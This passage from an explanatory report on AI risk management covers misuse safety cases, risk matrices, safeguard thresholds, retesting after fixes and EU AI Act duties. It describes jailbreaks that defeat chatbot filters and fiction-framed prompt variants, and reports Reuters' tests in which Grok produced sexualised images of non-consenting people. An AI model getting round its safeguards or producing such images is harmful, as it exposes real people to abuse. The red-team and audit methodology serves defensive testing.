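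Errors in the number of attempts and the damage matter even more because the formula multiplies the two. If each could be three times higher or lower than the experts think, the $4 million estimate could range from about $0.4 million to $36 million. A developer should therefore report how much each input would have to change to alter the decision.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* acknowledges that some of the model's six main assumptions are false, but argues that developers can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which would be false if attackers shared methods. Another is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, but more people might also try an attack if the assistant made it look easier.

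The safety case calls the whole calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but defends it as generally more helpful than no model. This defense seems right for comparing how much options such as stricter identity checks or a better filter would reduce risk, because errors in the number of attempts or the damage affect both options alike. The defense is much less convincing when an estimate falls just below the threshold. Pessimistic inputs would make such a result safer to rely on, but the safety case warns that too much pessimism causes false alarms and burdens developers unnecessarily.

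The model can also help set deadlines. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless while some attackers are partway through their work. The risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that promises to respond within one month has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. But the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers.

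This model doesn't fit Entry A well because it assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, whereas one recipe obtained in an afternoon might be enough for a poisoning. The safety case leaves such fast-moving threats as an open problem, because a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time. For Entry A, the expected number of working recipes is a cruder measure than expected harm, but it requires far fewer guesses.

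### What colour-coded ratings can hide

Many organisations plot likelihood against impact on a grid, called a risk matrix, and colour the cells from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that these grids can mislead people who use them to set priorities, partly because they can give very different risks the same rating. The company's own scale has this fault. When the estimate for Entry A rose from 10 successes a year to 115, the measured rate alone would have left Entry A's score at 10, below the 12 that Entry B had before the company split that entry.

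Cox calculates that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. The categories require judgement, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings.

A matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, most easily when severe events are rare and minor ones are common. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. The matrix counts any score above 0.5 as high, and it rates a risk medium if one score is high and low if neither is. A risk with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 is then rated medium, and one with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 is rated low. But multiplying severity by likelihood gives 0.09 for the first risk and 0.14 for the second. In this example, every medium-rated risk is smaller than every low-rated one, so a manager would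 do better by choosing at random.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked this criticism against Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were indeed rarer. Risks in the green category differed by a factor of 1,000, but every yellow risk was larger than every green one. The researchers found reversed rankings only after adding invented data points based on the pattern in the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but shouldn't rely on them alone.

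Defenders of matrices mostly value them for sorting and discussion. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for judging how significant a new safety concern is and which level of management should review it, so that senior managers aren't swamped with minor issues. Talbot (2018) lists Cox's objections but still considers matrices very effective for getting timely results in a risk workshop. A rough rating is good enough for these purposes if someone looks at the underlying numbers before spending much money. The software and information company Wolters Kluwer, however, argues that time spent debating whether a likelihood is 3 or 4 would be better spent checking that the critical controls are reliable.

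*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix wasn't always easier to understand than plain text. People understood the matrix better when its labels grew in proportion to the risk, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The company's likelihood scale has a similar problem to the 1 to 5 labels, because a score of 3 can mean a success rate five times as high as the top of score 2. The company can keep the colours for ranking, but Entry A should also include the estimate of 115 successes and the range from 42 to 250.

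### Measurable limits in company frameworks

The company could compare Entry A with an explicit limit only because it had set one before the test. In their review for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues looked for similar limits in the 12 developers' frameworks. They wanted each company to specify how effective its safeguards must be once a model reaches a stated level of capability.

None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds. The reviewers give the example of a rule that the jailbreak success rate must be below 1%. Some companies described their aims in words, and OpenAI scored 75% for this because it set separate goals for resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use and restricting access. But no company gave evidence in advance that its safeguards would be sufficient, and none defined the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. A framework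 that combined the best answers to every question about analysing and evaluating risk would still have scored only 28% in that area, so the companies couldn't have fixed this just by learning from one another.

xAI came closest to a numerical limit. Its 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Stelling and colleagues classified this as a measure of danger, while the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) simply counted it as a quantitative threshold. If xAI measured the rate with its filters running, the limit did restrict how often its safeguards could fail, whichever category it belongs in.

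The number was still hard to interpret because, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the blog ailabwatch pointed out, xAI hadn't specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. A filter that lets through 1 in 20 plainly worded questions might let through nearly all of them under a skilled attack. xAI's June 2026 framework refers to risk tiers and safety margins, but its sections on accepting and reducing risk contain no such number.

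The SaferAI review is limited because it scored published commitments rather than what companies do, and its standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades. Several frameworks have also changed since the review. The reviewers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. In April, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement to add a lower capability level for spotting less extreme risks sooner.

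Measurable limits seem to have remained scarce after at least some of these revisions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside. A company that builds its chatbot on one of these developers' models will therefore probably have to set Entry A's limit itself and specify the attackers, number of tries and scoring rule for it.

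## Retesting after a fix and deciding when to test again

A finding should stay open until a retest shows that the repair works. An engineer's message that the filter is fixed is evidence from inquiry, the weakest kind in the auditors' ranking. Entry A needs a status between "open" and "closed", such as "repaired, awaiting retest", with a retest date and the name of a tester who didn't make the repair. Its residual risk should stay at 15 until the repair passes.

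### Repeating the failed cases and adding new ones

The retest starts with the six prompts that got past the filter. Testers should run each one many times, because a prompt that produces a recipe only one time in ten will often look fixed even if nothing has changed. Such a prompt has a 59% chance of producing no recipe in five tries (0.9^5 = 0.59), and getting that chance below 5% takes 29 tries. The company should therefore measure how often each prompt works before engineers start repairs.

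Even if all six prompts stop working, the weakness behind them may remain. If the engineers retrain the filter on the one prompt that disguised its request as fiction, the filter may learn to recognise that prompt's detective story rather than fictional disguises in general. Appendix A of *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a way to test such repairs. When a red-team member finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variants and gives each one to a different member.

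Suppose the original prompt now fails in all 30 tries, but 25 of 40 variants still work, compared with 32 before the engineers retrained the filter. The engineers have blocked the original prompt but left most of the weakness. They shouldn't see the variants before the retest, or they may train the filter on those too.

The retest also needs enough new prompts that are unrelated to the old failures. The first test had six failures in 520 prompts. A filter that still failed at that rate would have a 31% chance of handling 100 new prompts without a failure, so a clean result on 100 prompts is only weak evidence of improvement. With 520 new prompts, that chance would fall to 0.2%.

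Finally, the testers should measure the filter's side effects again. A filter that has just been trained to catch harmful requests framed as fiction may start blocking legitimate requests from novelists. The company's 1% limit on wrongly blocked requests covers all legitimate requests together, so the filter could meet it while wrongly blocking a much higher share of requests for help with stories. The retest should report the rate for those requests separately.

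### Retesting face-analysis products

Early audits of face-analysis software show how much the choice of retest cases matters. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit's disclosure.

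In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the companies' updated software on the original photographs in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The companies had not received the photographs, which made it harder to tune the software to them. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The difference suggests that the first audit prompted the improvements, although nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier versions in the same way.

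IBM had tested its new version on its own replica of the photographs and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The independent retest found a rate of 17.0%. IBM counted only guesses in which its software was more than 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every guess. A retest therefore has to use the same scoring rule as the first test, or the effect of changing the rule may be mistaken for an effect of the fix.

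In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) then tried new photographs and new tasks. They used pictures of 80 celebrities and compared each product's accuracy across darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. When the products guessed gender, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which had also released a new version after its audit. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited. But when the products guessed age, the gaps for Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points.

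The repairs also worked on new photographs, although pictures of celebrities may be easier than most. They didn't extend to the related task of guessing ages. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only what the auditors measured. Their data can't show whether that happened here, because the age guesses hadn't been tested before and guessing ages is harder for every product. Still, a company that has fixed one use of a model has little reason to assume that it has fixed the others.

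### Grok's image restrictions

A fix may also block only one route to the harm. In January 2026, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after users of the social network X generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. The first restriction limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but still let subscribers make them. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription. Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective", according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*.

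By the middle of the month, X had announced a second set of restrictions, which blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on X and added further limits in places where such images are illegal. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test of what Grok would still produce. Nine reporters in the US and UK gave the chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the person hadn't consented.

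The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the Reuters report, gives the results of two rounds:

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 successful requests, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images. The restriction seems to have worked where X applied it, but the same model still complied with most private requests.

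The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of a further repair. A two-proportion z-test gives a z of about 1.6, so chance alone could produce a gap this large about one time in ten. X and xAI didn't respond to questions about whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. The reporters may also have used different prompts in each round, which would make the rates hard to compare even with larger samples.

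Grok did not produce a sexualised image in 24 cases across both rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it gave no response, returned a generic error or drew someone else. Counting all 24 as successes for the safeguard would overstate how well it worked. The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all, so a safeguard evidently could recognise these requests.

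Regulators did not reach a quick verdict. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January, and the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, said its own investigation was a matter of the highest priority. The lesson for Entry A is that if the company repairs the filter for typed messages, the retest should also cover voice, images, the mobile app and any other way of reaching the same model.

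### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud-detection model shows why a model should be retested on new people after a bias correction. The model, called Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* traces the model through three stages, using tests the city ran for the journalists.

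The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It chose to measure the false positive share, which is the percentage of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. This was 17.7% for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

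To correct this, the city reweighted the training records, much as Entry B's developer did. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the rest, and it did the reverse among those who hadn't. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. The city said in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

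From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

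The training data explains part of the failure. More than half of the records came from people who had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such records will tend to flag too many people, which the city could have countered by raising the score needed for a flag. That might not have removed the reversed bias, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain. With only three months of applications, some of that bias may have been due to chance.

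The correction also had a side effect. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the gap grew after the city corrected only for nationality. A retest of Entry B should therefore include every group the company can measure, not just the women the stronger correction is meant to help.

In Amsterdam's pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants. The city could still have made a comparison by having caseworkers screen a random sample in parallel or by running the uncorrected model in the background. The pilot's results are also limited because privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures.

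For Entry B, the company can test a revised tool on last year's applications within days, but it can't tell whether the revision works on new applicants until enough of them apply. If 20 women a month apply for the analyst job, it takes almost seven months to reach 132, the number per group at which a gap of 50% to 38% became statistically significant. Until then, the finding stays open, with a note that the tool has passed only on old data.

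### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's case is the longest-running of the four, and a court supervised it. In 2022, the US government accused the company of letting its algorithms show housing advertisements to some groups more than others. Under a settlement summarised on the U.S. Department of Justice's page about the case, Meta built a control called the Variance Reduction System. While an advertisement is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with those who could have, and adjusts Meta's bids for advertising space to make the two groups more similar.

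The settlement measures the remaining difference as "variance":

Variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

Both shares are measured in impressions, the number of times people see an advertisement. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of an advertisement's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for a set proportion of its housing advertisements.

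The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. Among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, 95.1% met the 10% limit for sex, against a target of 91.7%, and 85.5% met it for estimated race, against a target of 81.0%. Meta also met every other target.

These figures depend heavily on Meta's own data. Meta proposed the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and paid for its work. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and its answers matched Meta's exactly. The match is good evidence that Meta's arithmetic was right but little evidence that the totals were. Guidehouse also tested the method, which infers a person's race from surname and location, on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how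 confident Meta had to be in an estimate of race before counting it.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran an independent retest with the control on and off. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labelled one ad in each pair as housing to switch the control on, and showed both ads to similar audiences. Half of the pairs measured race and half measured gender. For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the control and below 10% in all 18 with it. For gender, the variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without the control.

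The result for race supports Meta's claim, but the researchers couldn't see the eligible audience. They estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that had the system on, which may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they were. The audiences with and without the system still clearly differed, and that comparison doesn't depend on the estimate.

The retest also measured effects that the settlement didn't cover. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using an advertisement for a hair product, both groups saw it less. An advertiser with a fixed budget therefore told fewer people about the opportunity, and the gap narrowed partly because the better-served group saw the advertisements less.

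Some of this follows from how the settlement defined success. If men and women have equal shares of the eligible audience, an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the impressions. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could miss the limit for race on all the largest ones and still pass. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this, but they recommend checking large and small advertisements separately.

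Meta also voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, as it had announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The system seems to have done much less for these advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as housing, Black users made up 43–44% of its audience. When they labelled it as jobs or credit, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the system. This test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but Meta still shouldn't assume that results for housing hold for jobs.

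Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page, the docket had no entries after January 2023 when it was last updated in November 2025, so no dispute over compliance seems to have reached the judge by then.

### What should trigger a new test

A retest closes a finding, but the control can fail again later. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing again after significant changes to a system, such as a new model version, a link to web search or the ability to read longer inputs. It also lists changes outside the developer's control, such as the discovery of a new way past safeguards. The imaginary company could turn these ideas into a schedule:

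| Trigger | Entry A: chatbot | Entry B: screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| New model, filter or settings | Repeat the test with the filter on and off | Run the old and new versions on the same applications |
| New users, data or features | Attack through the new feature | Audit each new job, or any job whose applicants have changed |
| Incident or complaint | Reproduce it, then try variants | Run paired tests and audit the job concerned |
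| Newly published attack | Try it on the live filter the same day | Try it if applicants could hide instructions in CVs |
| Fixed date | Every month | Every quarter, with a full audit each year |

The first trigger works only if the company knows about the change. A supplier may update a model without telling its customers, so the contract should require notice. The fixed date is meant to catch changes that nobody noticed or reported. It is a poor substitute for the other triggers. A company that relies only on a yearly audit, such as the one Local Law 144 requires, could use a faulty new version for eleven months before anyone tests it.

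A full red-team exercise after every small change would be too expensive, so the AI Security Institute uses three tiers of testing. The first tier is automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If a result is worrying, the institute runs tests with some manual work, which take another one to two weeks. If necessary, experts then spend several weeks on the third tier.

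In tiered testing, the automated test can miss a problem that would have triggered the more expensive expert test. The Institute treats this as an open question. The earlier comparison of FAR.AI's random attacks with its experts' attacks suggests that the risk is real, so the company should sometimes run the expert test even when the automated one finds nothing.

### Why reaction time sets the interval

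*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* proposes a stricter policy for developers whose models could contribute to large-scale harm. The developer releases the model only if its estimated risk is below a threshold. After release, the red team keeps attacking, and the developer feeds the results into the uplift model described earlier. If risk is forecast to pass the threshold, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before it does.

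To act before the estimated damage reaches the threshold, a developer needs a margin. Suppose the threshold is $5 million of expected damage a year, the developer needs a month to respond, and in the worst case the estimate could rise by $1.5 million in that month. The developer has to act once the estimate reaches $3.5 million. The protected assistant in the earlier example, at $4 million, is below the threshold but would already be too risky under this policy.

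The safety case allows one month for the response, a figure it calls arbitrary, out of the three months that the risk takes to pass the threshold in the jailbreak simulation described earlier. If the developer tests at intervals, the time between tests uses up some of those three months too:

Longest interval = time until risk passes the threshold − time to run and grade the test − time to respond

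With 90 days until the threshold, five days for the test and 30 for the response, the tests can be at most 55 days apart. Monthly tests would be frequent enough, but with quarterly tests, a jailbreak that appeared just after one test could go unrepaired for 125 days, 35 days too long. A developer that could respond in ten days could wait up to 75 days between tests, so practising the response can partly replace more frequent testing. The safety case recommends such drills before release.

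In general, it prefers continuous testing, perhaps through a standing bounty, because it is hard to estimate how the risk changes between tests. But testers may not find a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private, in which case the developer gets no warning. The 90 days still start when the jailbreak begins to work.

The interval for Entry A is much shorter. The company expects 10,000 harmful attempts a year, and its 2% limit allows 200 of them to succeed. If a published jailbreak made the filter useless and every attacker used it, 40% of attempts would succeed, or about 11 a day. About 330 could succeed in the month between tests, which is more than the annual limit. The company therefore needs a small automated test every day and someone with the authority to switch off the chatbot, in addition to the fuller monthly test.

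### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also treats risk management as continuous, but it doesn't base a testing interval on reaction time. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life and review the process regularly. High-risk systems include recruitment tools such as Entry B's. The article's specific testing duty applies during development and before the system goes on the market.

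After that, Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs and uses it to reassess the risks. A substantial modification, which resembles the first trigger in the table, generally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. A company that only uses the system has lighter duties, such as monitoring it, telling the provider about risks and suspending its use if it appears dangerous.

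These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. So as of December 2026, they probably don't apply to Entry B's developer yet, but the company should confirm the date with its lawyers.

The Act's explicit duty to carry out adversarial testing is in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document such tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The article does not specify an attack success rate or an interval between tests. It covers the developer of the model underneath Entry A's chatbot, but not normally a company that builds a chatbot on that model and adds a filter, so the company's monthly test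 of the filter remains voluntary.
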